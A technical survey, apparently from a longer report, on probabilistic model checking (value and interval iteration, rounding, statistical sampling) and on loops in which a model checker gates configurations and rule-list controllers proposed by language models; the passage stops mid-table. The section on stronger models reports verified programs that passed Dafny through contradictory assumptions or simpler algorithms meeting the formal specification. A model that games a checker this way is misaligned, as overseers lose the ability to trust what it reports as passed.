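The standard method for Markov decision processes is value iteration. It starts with 0 for every state whose probability is still unknown and applies the equations repeatedly. After *k* rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the goal within *k* steps. A customer at the start of the booking site has a 0.087 probability of finishing within three steps, and this value rises towards 0.931 with more rounds.

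According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the program compares the values from successive rounds of the computation and, by default, stops when the largest relative difference falls below one in a million. The values may still be far from the ones they are converging toward, because a small difference between rounds only shows that they are changing slowly.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an example with only five states in which the correct probability is 0.75. With a precision setting of 10⁻⁶, the free model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times as large as the setting suggests. A setting of 10⁻⁸ gave a closer result, 0.7497, but neither result came with any indication of its error.

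Values often change slowly from round to round when a model uses short time steps. Suppose a provider keeps requests in a queue, again with invented numbers. In each microsecond, it answers a request with probability 0.000009, loses it with probability 0.000001, and otherwise keeps it waiting, so it eventually loses one request in ten. Value iteration with a relative threshold of one in a million stops after about 240,000 rounds and gives a loss probability of 0.091. If the operator permits at most 0.095, the configuration passes the check even though its true loss probability of 0.1 breaks the requirement.

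Value iteration approaches the true value from below. A value that is too low can only cause an unnecessary rejection when the requirement sets a minimum, such as "success at least 0.995", but it can let a bad configuration through when the requirement limits failures or costs. Since every request in the queue eventually ends, the operator could make the error harmless by checking the success probability instead of the loss probability, but no similar substitution works for costs.

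*Interval iteration* solves the problem more generally. It runs the same computation twice, once from a value that is certainly too low and once from one that is certainly too high (0 and 1 for probabilities). The true value always lies between the two results, and the computation stops when they are close enough together. In the queue example, the bounds after 240,000 rounds are 0.091 and 0.182, which don't yet show whether the loss is at most 0.095. About 60,000 rounds later, the lower bound passes 0.095, and the gate can reject the configuration without computing the value more precisely.

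A safe gate compares the threshold with the less favourable bound on the computed value, which is the lower bound when a success probability must be at least 0.995 and the upper bound when an expected cost must be at most 1.5. Arya and colleagues apply this rule with PRISM's interval iteration at a precision of 10⁻⁹. If the threshold lies between the bounds, or if the bounds don't converge, they use Storm with another method, and with exact arithmetic if necessary. A check that takes longer than 900 seconds counts as a failure. To rank candidates during the search for good rule lists, they use a faster checker without error bounds, but PRISM must verify a rule list before the system uses it.

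Interval iteration can be slow, and it took about 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's five-state model. It also needs a starting value above the true one, which is harder to find for costs than for probabilities, which never exceed 1. One solution is to calculate how often the system can be expected to visit each state and derive a maximum cost from that.

Quatmann and Katoen's alternative, which Arya and colleagues use in Storm as their second method, needs no such starting value. After each round, it keeps two probabilities for every state: that the system has already reached the goal, and that the outcome is still undecided. It then uses the decided cases to bound the probability that the undecided ones will reach the goal. In the queue example, one round is enough. Of the requests that leave the queue in the first microsecond, the provider loses one in ten. A request that is still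 waiting is in the same situation as before, so the same ratio applies to it, and both bounds equal 0.1. Real models are rarely this simple. On a large set of benchmarks, the method was about 20 percent faster on average than interval iteration.

A sound method also needs a correct implementation. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode for Quatmann and Katoen's method has a subtle omission, which causes problems on only one of 78 benchmark models. In the model checker mcsta, interval iteration for expected costs does not converge on some inputs. Kohlen and colleagues therefore wrote a version of interval iteration with a machine-checked proof that covers everything from the mathematics to the low-level code. It is about as fast as ordinary model checkers. The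 proof covers the probability of reaching a state but not expected costs, so a gate that checks a cost requirement would still depend partly on unproved code.

### Rounding errors

Computers normally store numbers with about 16 significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a request can succeed by two routes, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the requirement is a success probability of *more than* 0.3. The true sum is exactly 0.3, so the configuration should fail, but in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so it passes.

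Interval iteration alone doesn't prevent this, because rounding can push a lower bound above the true value. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) confirmed that the then-current versions of PRISM, Storm and mcsta still had the problem, even with interval iteration. Kohlen and colleagues' program avoids it with directed rounding, in which the processor always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. This makes the interval very slightly wider but keeps the true value inside it.

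Exact arithmetic stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 and never rounds. It would settle the case above, but it is much slower on large models, so it makes sense to save it for the few checks that remain undecided. Rounding is the smallest of these problems in practice, because a monitor can't measure a success rate to 16 digits. An operator who cares about a difference of 0.00000000000000004 should probably choose a stricter threshold. Stopping too early, by contrast, caused an error of 0.025 in Quatmann and Katoen's example, which is enough to matter in almost any system.

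### Sampling runs from the model

All of these methods need the whole model, and the number of states grows quickly as components are added. Each of Gerasimou's underwater sensors has five states, so *n* sensors together have 5ⁿ, and ten sensors have nearly ten million. PRISM can handle models of roughly that size, and Arya and colleagues used it to check one with 14.1 million states. But Gerasimou also cites a simple cloud service with four servers, two application instances and two databases, whose full model has 176 trillion states.

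*Statistical model checking* generates random runs, counts how many satisfy the requirement and calculates a confidence interval, all without building the full model. It stores little more than the current state of one run, so its memory use barely grows with the size of the model. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls such a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the confidence level specifies, for example 95 percent of the time.

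The number of runs depends on the statistical method. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, the Okamoto bound, a common formula, requires

*k* ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445 runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the distribution of the number of successes, needs at most 9,701 samples. Budde and colleagues recommend it because it is equally sound and gives narrower intervals, especially for probabilities near 0 or 1, which are the ones that matter for a reliability requirement.

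The gate can treat a confidence interval much like the bounds from interval iteration. It answers yes if the whole interval meets the threshold, no if the whole interval misses it, and unknown otherwise. For provider A with three attempts, 500 runs without a failure give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.9926 to 1. This includes the 0.995 threshold, so the gate can't approve the configuration. With 2,000 runs and two failures, about the expected number, the interval is roughly 0.9964 to 0.9999, and the configuration passes. The language model's original proposal would fail about 20 times in 2,000 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 0.985 to 0.994, entirely below the threshold.

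The remaining chance of a wrong answer matters more when a language model keeps sending proposals. A 95 percent interval that divides its error equally between both ends gives a bad configuration up to a 2.5 percent chance of passing. If the model submits 20 bad proposals, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40 percent. By the Okamoto formula, raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent takes only about twice as many runs and reduces that chance to about 1 percent. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

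Many statistical model checkers don't achieve their stated confidence by default. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that five of eight used a sound method for probabilities when the user sets the number of runs in advance, but only two of ten did when the user sets the desired precision. Several of the others compute a new interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This favours samples that happen to look precise, so the intervals miss the true value too often. PRISM's statistical mode was among the tools with unsound defaults, which is easy to overlook because PRISM also offers interval iteration.

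Expected costs are harder to estimate by sampling, because a rare and very expensive outcome can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues tested the textbook confidence interval on a model with such an outcome. In samples of 500 runs, the expensive case often never occurred, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true expected cost only about 39 percent of the time. A sound method requires knowing the largest possible cost of a single run. In the provider example, a request makes at most three attempts at 1 cent each, so it costs between 1 and 3 cents. After 2,000 runs, a standard inequality puts the expected cost within about 0.06 cents of the sample average, which is easily precise enough to distinguish 1.11 cents from 1.5 cents.

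If the service could retry without limit, its cost would have no maximum. Budde and colleagues prove that a sound interval is still possible in theory, but their proof involves an enormous number of steps to consider, even for tiny models. Their practical method gives only a lower bound on the expected cost. With a limit of 1.5 cents, a gate can reject a configuration whose lower bound exceeds the limit, but it can't use the bound to approve one.

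## Rejecting a proposal and asking for another

In the web-service example, the gate rejected the proposal to use provider A with two attempts because its success probability was slightly too low. The simplest response is to keep the current configuration running, tell the language model why the proposal was rejected, and ask for another. This repeats until a proposal passes or time runs out.

### A learner and a model checker

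Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan (2020) describe the clearest early version of this loop, which uses no language model, in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*. They designed it for a street fair in L'Aquila, Italy, with about 25,000 visitors. Battery-powered sensors track people and cars at three venues and two car parks, and displays guide visitors to free spaces. When a crowd suddenly arrives or leaves, the sensors send data more often. The system should use little energy and keep the number of messages within a range, since too many congest the network and too few make the information inaccurate.

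The managing system can organise the network in three patterns. In the decentralised pattern, each sensor makes its own decisions. In the centralised pattern, one coordinator decides for all the sensors, and in the semi-decentralised pattern, several controllers each coordinate a group of them. A reinforcement learner picks the pattern using Q-learning, which keeps a table of scores for every action in every situation, adjusts the scores according to the results, and picks the action with the highest score.

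A decision takes four steps:

1. Neural networks forecast the energy use, the traffic and the behaviour of each sensor over the next 600 seconds.
2. The learner picks the pattern with the highest score.
3. A program builds a Markov model of the network under that pattern, and PRISM computes the expected energy use and the expected number of messages over the 600 seconds.
4. If both values are within their limits, the learner receives a reward and the system adopts the pattern. Otherwise the learner receives a penalty and has to pick again.

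The next decision follows 60 seconds later. Its new forecasts also serve as feedback on the pattern that the system adopted last time.

Cámara and colleagues simulated 24 hours of the fair with each method. The utility score rewards savings in energy and traffic and subtracts penalties for violations.

| Method | Utility | Energy violations | Traffic too high | Traffic too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
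| Learner and checker combined | 355 | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Learner alone | 273 | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Checker alone | 218 | 25 | 26 | 3 |
| Best fixed pattern (semi-decentralised) | 187 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The learner and checker together had the highest utility. The paper's text gives the gain over the learner alone as 39 percent, but the figures in its table work out to 30 percent (355.24 against 272.98). The stated gain of 63 percent over the checker alone matches the table.

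The check prevented most of the learner's energy violations but reduced its traffic violations only from 25 to 23. One likely reason is that PRISM computed expected values from forecasts. The forecasts can be wrong, and even with a perfect forecast, actual traffic can exceed a limit when its expected value does not.

The low score of the checker alone is more surprising. It checked all three patterns at every decision and took the one with the best predicted result, so with an accurate model it should have been hard to beat. Cámara and colleagues attribute its score to the lack of feedback from past decisions. The learner could gradually stop choosing patterns that repeatedly did worse than predicted, while the checker made the same mistake each time. These results come from one simulated day, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

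The learner needed one correction per decision on average and sometimes as many as six. Since there were only three patterns, six rejections in a row mean that it repeated some that had already failed. The low learning rate of 0.02 probably explains this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rejected pattern had the highest score, 1.00, the next-best pattern has 0.95, and the penalty is −1. Ignoring a small term for future rewards, the rejected pattern's new score is 0.98 × 1.00 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96, which is still the highest, so the learner picks it again. Keeping a list of the patterns that had already failed in the current round would have prevented this. The repeats added little delay here, because each correction took about a second and a whole decision about two.

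### The same loop with a language model

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the loop for language models. A language model generates a candidate plan, and external critics examine it. If every critic that checks correctness accepts the plan, the system may use it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt.

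The loop is *sound* if every plan it accepts is correct, which depends only on the critics. It is *complete* if it finds a correct plan whenever one exists, which depends on the language model because the critics can only accept plans that the model proposes. With GPT-4-era models, up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82 percent in Blocks World, a standard planning task about stacking blocks. The rate reached only about 10 percent when the actions and objects had misleading names, because the models rarely proposed a plausible plan.

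The critics have to be reliable programs. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 check its own answers to graph-colouring problems, which require colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. With this self-checking, its success rate fell from 16 to 2 percent. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

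A rejection also has a less lasting effect on a language model than on the learner in L'Aquila, because the penalty permanently changed the learner's table, while a rejection leaves the model's weights unchanged. The reason for a rejection therefore affects the model's later proposals only while it remains in the prompt.

### How many tries it takes

If each try passes with probability *q*, independently of the others, then *k* tries all fail with probability

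(1 − *q*)ᵏ.

For *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 7, the probability that every try fails is 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so the loop finds an acceptable proposal 92 percent of the time. On average it takes 1/*q* ≈ 3.3 tries to find one. For a weaker model with *q* = 0.05, seven tries all fail about 70 percent of the time. At the 7.6 seconds that POLARIS needed for a full round of reasoning, seven tries take 53 seconds, nearly as long as a new server takes to start in SWIM.

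The formula is too optimistic for language models, because some situations are much harder for them than others. Suppose a model's proposals pass with probability 0.6 in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average is 0.3, but the chance that seven tries all fail is 50 percent instead of 8 percent, because more tries help only in the situations that the model can handle.

The results of Stechly and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds: the Game of 24 (combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24), graph colouring, Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, a version with disguised names. In one condition, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no record of earlier answers, until a reliable checker accepted an answer. In the feedback conditions, the prompt also contained all earlier answers and some information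 about what was wrong with them. The third column below applies the formula to the success rate for one try.

| Task | One try | 15 tries by the formula | 15 fresh tries, actual | Feedback: "wrong" | Feedback: first error | Feedback: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 54% | 28% | 36% | 38% | – |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 93% | 40% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | over 99% | 68% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
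| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 46% | 9% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

The actual success rates for fresh tries are far below the formula's values in every row. For graph colouring, ten further tries raised the rate only from 40 to 44 percent. Repeated sampling mostly solved the problems that GPT-4 was capable of solving and left the rest unsolved.

When the prompt includes earlier answers, they also influence later ones, and a model that has just seen its own failed answer may produce a slight variation of it. Even without an exact record of the conversation, models return to the same ideas. In a follow-up experiment in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026), only 59.1 percent of the proposals were distinct, although almost all had a valid format. Repeating a rejected proposal wastes a try, because a deterministic gate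 will reject it again. The gate can recognise the repeat from a list and skip the computation, but the system has already waited for the language model to produce it.

### What to put in the rejection

A gate that computes probabilities can give reasons at several levels of detail. For provider A with two attempts, it could return any of these:

- **A bare refusal:** the proposal failed.
- **The measured values:** the success probability is 0.990 and must be at least 0.995, while the expected cost is 1.10 cents and may be up to 1.5.
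- **The failing state:** one request in a hundred ends in the state *failed*, after two unsuccessful calls to provider A.

The second message shows that the proposal narrowly missed one requirement and easily met the other. The third shows where the failures happen and suggests a third attempt. In larger models, the failing state is harder to report. When a deterministic plan fails, the step where it fails is enough to explain the rejection. A probabilistic requirement permits some failures, so a single failed run doesn't prove a violation. The explanation may have to include many runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit.

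The table above gives only limited support for the idea that more detailed feedback leads to better proposals. In three of the four tasks, naming the errors worked about as well as just saying "wrong", and 15 fresh tries did about as well as either, though they did moderately worse in the Game of 24. Fresh tries also use fewer tokens, since the prompt doesn't grow with each round. With 25 fresh tries, GPT-4 did better in those three tasks than with any kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a reliable checker.

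Blocksworld is a clear exception. The success rate was 87 percent when the message named the first error, compared with 60 percent for a bare refusal and 68 percent for fresh tries. The error was an action that was impossible at that point in the plan, such as picking up a block with another on top. This kind of mistake can often be fixed locally, whereas in graph colouring, changing one point's colour to fix a conflict can easily create another.

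The main experiment by de Curtò and de Zarzà fits this explanation. Language models proposed the structure of numerical methods for solving differential equations, and deterministic programs calculated the coefficients and checked the result. After a rejection, the model sometimes received a diagnosis and a request to repair its proposal. Repaired proposals passed about as often (20 of 42) as new proposals made after a rejection (25 of 55). The program could identify the conflicting constraints in 638 infeasible proposals. Of these, 637 violated conditions that link the whole structure, so a small repair would rarely have been enough.

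A record of many earlier results was more useful than a single diagnosis. The models' proposals passed 55 percent of the time with a full archive of measurements, 27 percent with an archive of only structural information, and 17 percent with no archive. Random proposals passed 13 percent of the time. Choices based on expert knowledge passed 50 percent of the time, so the models were not clearly better than a good human rule. The schedules that assigned models to roles also differed between the conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, the results are a reason to give a language model the computed values of earlier proposals, including those from previous adaptations.

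### Stronger models and easier loopholes

The results for GPT-4 are old, and newer models make better use of error messages. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms with proofs of correctness. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate over 15 rounds of repair. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early, and its repairs were no better than parallel fresh attempts using the same amount of computation. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), where language models suggested conditions that hold throughout a program's loops, the effect of feedback also depended on the model. Adding a model checker's counterexamples to the prompt didn't help and often made the suggestions worse, particularly with smaller models.

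Repeated feedback can also lead a model to satisfy the check without doing the task. Gemini's solutions passed Dafny's verifier on 56 percent of the problems, but they also passed a second review, which checked whether they implemented the requested algorithm, on only 40 percent of all the problems. Some programs contained a contradictory assumption, from which the verifier can prove anything. Others implemented a simpler algorithm that met the same formal specification. A gate that checks configurations can prevent such contradictory assumptions by not letting proposals set measured values, such as provider A's success rate. Simpler solutions that miss the intended task pass because of gaps in the requirements, and each additional try gives the model another chance to find a gap.

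All these tasks are deterministic, so the results are indirect evidence for a gate that computes probabilities. Arya and colleagues tested feedback based on computed probabilities, but on whole controllers, which raise further questions.

### Rewriting adaptation code after failed tests

*Feedback-based Automated Verification in Vibe Coding of CAS Adaptation* (Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-adaptive software. In this work, a language model writes the managing system's code in advance. A test program then runs the system from several starting situations and checks every adaptation. If the code violates a constraint, the run stops, and the model receives a report of the violation and rewrites the code.

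Some constraints are general. For example, the code must run, and every component must belong to exactly one group. Others describe the desired behaviour over time. For these, Töpfer and colleagues designed a logic whose central operator requires a condition to hold at least *n* times within the next *t* steps. One of their test systems is an invented game, so no model could have learned its exact rules in training. In the game, villagers farm, recruit warriors and fight a dragon, and a typical constraint is that they attack the dragon at least once in the first 15 steps.

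The experiment compared three kinds of feedback: violations of all constraints, violations of the general constraints only, and overall results such as the win rate. In half of the runs, the first prompt listed the behavioural constraints. Each combination of feedback and prompt ran ten times with GPT-5 nano, a small model. A run ended after ten failed versions.

When the first prompt listed the constraints, the kind of feedback made little difference in the game. Without the list, full reports of violations worked best, and some runs with other kinds of feedback never produced acceptable code. The pattern was similar in the second test system, in which drones protect fields from birds. There, GPT-5 nano often failed when neither the prompt nor the feedback included the behavioural constraints.

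This helps explain why the results differ from those for GPT-4. Stechly and colleagues gave the model the complete rules at the start, so an error message only repeated what the model could have worked out from them. In the runs without the list, a violation report gave the model a requirement it had never seen. Much of the benefit of detailed feedback may therefore have come from supplying missing instructions. An operator can get that benefit more easily by including all the requirements in the first prompt.

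In the experiments, when the only feedback was a win rate of 0 percent round after round, the model kept writing nearly identical code that behaved the same way. Töpfer and colleagues found that discarding the conversation and starting over might be better. This removes the influence of the failed answers, but it doesn't help if the problem is too hard for the model.

The constraints also caused difficulty, because in early trials some programs met all of them and still narrowly lost the game. The villagers recruited warriors at least three times, as one constraint required, but not often enough to win. Töpfer and colleagues solved the problem by adding the 15-step rule and a starting situation without warriors. In the drone example, the accepted programs did about as well as one written by hand, with median crop damage of 6.9 percent against 7.0 percent. These results are encouraging for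 small models, but like TAPA's simulated trials, test runs from selected starting situations don't establish a success probability.

### A claimed guarantee of convergence

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that a loop of a language model and a verifier eventually succeeds with probability 1. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding the conditions that hold throughout the code's loops, and proving it correct. Each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model repeats the stage until it succeeds. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ tries on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight tries when δ = 0.5.

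The calculation of the average is correct, but the result depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires δ to be greater than zero, the same at every stage, and unaffected by earlier failures. It also assumes that the process never moves backwards, but a failed proof may show that the code itself is wrong. The graph-colouring results are hard to reconcile with these assumptions. At a success rate of 16 percent per try, 25 tries should solve nearly 99 percent of the problems, but they solved 44 percent. Some requirements are also impossible to meet. If the operator in the web-service example lowered the cost limit to 1.10 cents, none of the six options would pass, so δ would be zero and the loop would never end.

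Dantas and colleagues describe more than 90,000 trials in which the process always succeeded and the average was very close to 4/δ. In these trials, a program added up random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier. This took about a tenth of a second in total. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence about real language models. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may drift in practice and leave tests with real models to future work. They suggest monitoring the success rate in the meantime and resetting the context when it drops.

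The theorem's other bound, which engineers are supposed to use for setting time limits, is wrong even under its own assumptions. It states that the probability of needing more than *k* tries is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.5 and *k* = 16, with the constant given in the proof, this comes to about 0.01 percent. The process needs more than 16 tries exactly when the first 16 contain at most three successes, and the probability of that is

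(1 + 16 + 120 + 560) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 1.1 percent,

nearly 90 times as high. The simulation by Dantas and colleagues agrees with the higher figure, since about one run in a hundred took 17 tries or more. The error arises because the process has to pass four stages in sequence, which makes long runs more common than the formula for a single stage allows.

A time limit should therefore come from measurements of the actual loop, preferably with separate figures for easy and hard situations. Some runs will still reach the limit without an acceptable proposal, so the system also needs a fallback.

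## Checking whole controllers written by a language model

Checking a whole controller takes more work than checking one configuration, because a single bad rule can do harm in thousands of situations. But the language model writes the controller only once, so the system doesn't have to query the model for every decision.

Arya and colleagues at Toronto, Waterloo and McGill published the fullest example of this approach in October 2026. In their system, language models write controllers that can serve many environments. Before the system uses a controller in a new environment, PRISM checks it on a model of that environment.

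### A robot on changing maps

Their main test is a grid world, which stands in for a robot that works in buildings with different floor plans. The robot starts in the top-left cell and has to visit three goals in order. Each move has a 70 percent chance of going as intended, and a chance of 0.15 of slipping to the left and the same of slipping to the right. A move into a wall or a fixed obstacle leaves the robot where it is. Another obstacle patrols a fixed path, one cell per step. There are three kinds of requirements:

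- The robot reaches each goal with probability at least 0.8.
- It doesn't enter a goal before the earlier ones, also with probability at least 0.8.
- On the way to each goal, it avoids the moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

These thresholds are lenient because the last one applies to each leg of the trip separately. If the legs are independent and a collision doesn't end the run, a controller could pass with only about 34 percent (0.7³) of its runs free of collisions.

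A model checker can also compute a good strategy for one map directly. But the strategy is a table with an entry for every state, and the states include the robot's position, so the table is useless on a larger map or one with the goals elsewhere. A controller that works on different maps has to refer to something other than particular cells.

*1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of a decision that stays right as the environment grows. The model is a chain of *k* blocks, each with an entrance and an exit. At the entrance, the best action is to continue to the exit, and at the exit it is to leave the block. The probability of getting through the whole chain is 0.5ᵏ⁻¹, which halves with each added block, but the same two rules are optimal for any length. Azeem and colleagues compute optimal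 strategies for a few small versions of a model, learn a decision tree from them, and apply it to much larger versions. This gave near-optimal results in 13 of 21 benchmark cases.

### Rule lists

The controllers of Arya and colleagues are rule lists, in which each rule has a condition and an action. The conditions use *features* that make sense on every map. For example, `closer` is true if a move shortens the path to the next goal, `wall` if it runs into a wall, `obstacle` if it runs into the moving obstacle, and `early` if it enters a goal out of turn. `risky` is true if the move could slip onto the patrol path or into a later goal.

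The first rule below comes from a list by Claude Haiku 5.5, and the other two simplify the rest of that list. An exclamation mark means "not", and `any` allows every move that meets the condition.

```
1. closer & !wall & !risky & !obstacle & !early -> any
2. !wall & !risky & !obstacle & !early          -> any
3. true                                         -> any
```

The first rule that allows at least one move decides, and the later ones don't matter in that state. Suppose the robot is in the top row and the moving obstacle is about to enter the cell on its right. Its options are:

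| Move | Relevant features | Chance of an immediate collision |
|---|---|---|
| Up | `wall`, `risky` | 0.15 |
| Right | `closer`, `obstacle` | 0.70 |
| Down | `closer`, `risky` | 0.15 |
| Left | none | 0 |

Rule 1 allows no move here, because both moves that bring the robot closer are dangerous. Rule 2 allows only the move to the left, so the robot backs away. The list contains no coordinates, so it works the same way next to any patrol path on a map of any size.

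### The worst case over the allowed moves

A rule can allow several moves in the same state. Such a list is a *permissive* controller, because it narrows the choice without settling it. To check one, PRISM combines the model of the map with a module that blocks every move the list forbids. It then assumes the least favourable choice among the remaining moves. For a requirement that sets a minimum probability, the equation for each undecided state becomes

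*x*ₛ = min over allowed actions *a* of Σₜ *P*(*s*, *a*, *t*) × *x*ₜ,

where *P*(*s*, *a*, *t*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *t*. For a requirement that sets a maximum, the minimum becomes a maximum. If the result meets the threshold, every way of choosing among the allowed moves does too, even one that uses memory or chance.

The idea comes from Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*. In their example, a robot has to reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. Going south first takes an average of 3.5 moves, and going east first takes 5. A controller that leaves both options open passes, because even the slower route meets the limit. Dräger and colleagues wanted this flexibility for systems in which an action might become unavailable at run time.

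Checking the worst case also makes it easy to combine requirements. PRISM can check each requirement separately, and a list that passes every check meets all of them together. This wouldn't work with best cases, because the safest controller and the fastest one may be different.

A real robot still has to pick one move, so Arya and colleagues *freeze* a list before deployment by adding a fixed order of preference and keeping only the first allowed move. Freezing only removes options, so it never makes a passing list fail, but it can make a failing list pass. If the limit in the example by Dräger and colleagues were 4 moves, the controller that allows both routes would fail, while a frozen version that prefers south would pass with 3.5. Freezing also removes the flexibility that permissive controllers were invented to provide.

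### Feedback and repair

To get a rule list, the system sends the language model a description of the dynamics, a few small training maps, the features and the requirements. PRISM then checks the list on every training map. If the list fails, the language model receives feedback and writes a complete new one. This continues for up to seven rounds, and the system runs six or eight such chains, each from scratch.

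As with the rejected configurations, one failed run doesn't explain why a probability is too low. The feedback therefore covers the requirements that the list misses by the most, up to three. For each requirement, it gives the two states from which a run is most likely to step into a state where it can no longer succeed. For each of those two states, it also gives the rule that applied, the moves that the rule allowed, and the features and immediate risk of every possible move.

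One such message concerned the requirement to avoid the moving obstacle on the way to the first goal. The worst case was 0.187, far below the threshold of 0.7. The message pointed to the state in the table above, where an earlier list allowed only the move down. The robot failed on the step from this state in 19.3 percent of all runs, nearly a quarter of the failures. In its next answer, the language model added `!risky` to the rule, which removed the dangerous move in this state and every similar one, on every map.

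The feedback never includes the best move, because the language model might then write an exception for one state instead of a better general rule. It does include the chain's earlier lists and their results. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes similar feedback for deterministic planning, where a language model writes a function that scores states. The prompt contains a state where the function fails, the scores of the states that follow it, and all earlier attempts. One bad state is enough to reject the function in that setting, so there is no need to calculate how often a run reaches it.

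After the last round, an ordinary search algorithm takes over from the language model. It starts with the best lists from all chains and tries small edits, such as dropping a rule, adding a condition or swapping two neighbouring rules. It keeps an edit if the sum of the worst-case results over all requirements and training maps improves. The system then selects the list that passes on the most training maps.

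Arya and colleagues illustrate the process with a robot that arrives at a new map. PRISM computes that, with its current list, the robot reaches the second goal before the third with probability 0.793 in the worst case. The threshold is 0.8, so the list fails, as does every other stored list. The language model and the search then produce a new list for this map and three of the old training maps. Its worst-case probability for the same requirement is 0.822, and it also meets the other requirements, so the robot uses it and the system stores it for later maps.

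### Results on new environments

The experiments used three language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model wrote lists for small training environments, and PRISM checked the lists on test environments not used in writing them. Verified coverage is the share of test environments on which a list meets every requirement.

The grid worlds came in two versions. One used random maps, with training maps of 9×9 to 11×11 cells and 42 test maps of up to 20×20. The other used three families of maps with different layouts, such as one where the goals lie in rooms connected by doors. Its training maps had 6×6 to 8×8 cells, and its 24 test maps per family had at least 15×15.

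In the Pac-Man domain, two ghosts move at random through a maze, and the probability that they catch Pac-Man must be at most 0.56. The language models received games of 14 to 18 steps, while the test games had 50 and 100 steps. In the third domain, a Mars rover's program assigns the radio and the wheels to two users and must never grant both at once.

The comparison included three other kinds of controllers: the decision trees of Azeem and colleagues, which test raw values such as the robot's row; decision trees that use the same features as the rule lists; and a neural network trained on those features by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

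| Controller | Random maps | Map families | Long Pac-Man games | Mars rover (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 ± 7.3% | 89.4 ± 9.8% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 ± 14.9% | 68.1 ± 30.5% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 ± 21.0% | 94.4 ± 4.7% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Trees, raw values | 1.2 ± 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Trees, same features | 57.7 ± 25.7% | 59.7 ± 52.1% | 0% | 33%, 0% |
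| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 ± 12.7% | 60.2 ± 45.3% | 0% | 0%, 0% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across controllers of the same kind. On the grid worlds, all three language models did better on average than every alternative, but a single list from GPT-6 Luna could be much worse than the model's average. Claude did best on random maps and Gemini on the families.

The lead of Claude's lists on the map families is less general than the averages suggest. The trees with the same features and the reinforcement learning policies both failed on every test map of one family. They averaged about 60 percent overall, so they passed on about 90 percent of the maps in the other two families. Claude's lists did better mainly because they passed on most maps in every family.

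In the Mars rover example, which had a perfect score, the controller's task is to make the rover's program fail. It chooses the order of events and tries to get both resources granted at once. To pass, its probability of success must be at least 95 percent of the highest possible. This is a reasonable test of whether a rule carries over to larger cases, but it isn't evidence that a language model can keep a rover safe. It was also a fairly easy test of reuse, since the best actions hardly change from one case to the next, and the trees with raw values also passed in every case.

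On Pac-Man, no controller of any kind passed on games longer than 20 steps. In a 50-step game, even the best possible strategy has a probability of being caught only 0.009 below the limit, so a controller has to be almost optimal to pass. For 100 steps, PRISM couldn't build the full model, and it's unknown whether any controller could meet the requirement. The rule lists came closest to the limit, but that doesn't help a system that has to meet the requirement. The check did keep all the failing controllers out of use.

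### How much the feedback helped

Arya and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of their method with Claude Haiku 5.5. One replaced the feedback with fresh attempts from the original prompt, under the same limits on chains and rounds. Another left out the step that makes repairs through small edits, and the last used only the first answer.

| Version | Random maps | Map families | Language model calls (random maps, families) |
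|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3% | 89.4% | 56, 36 |
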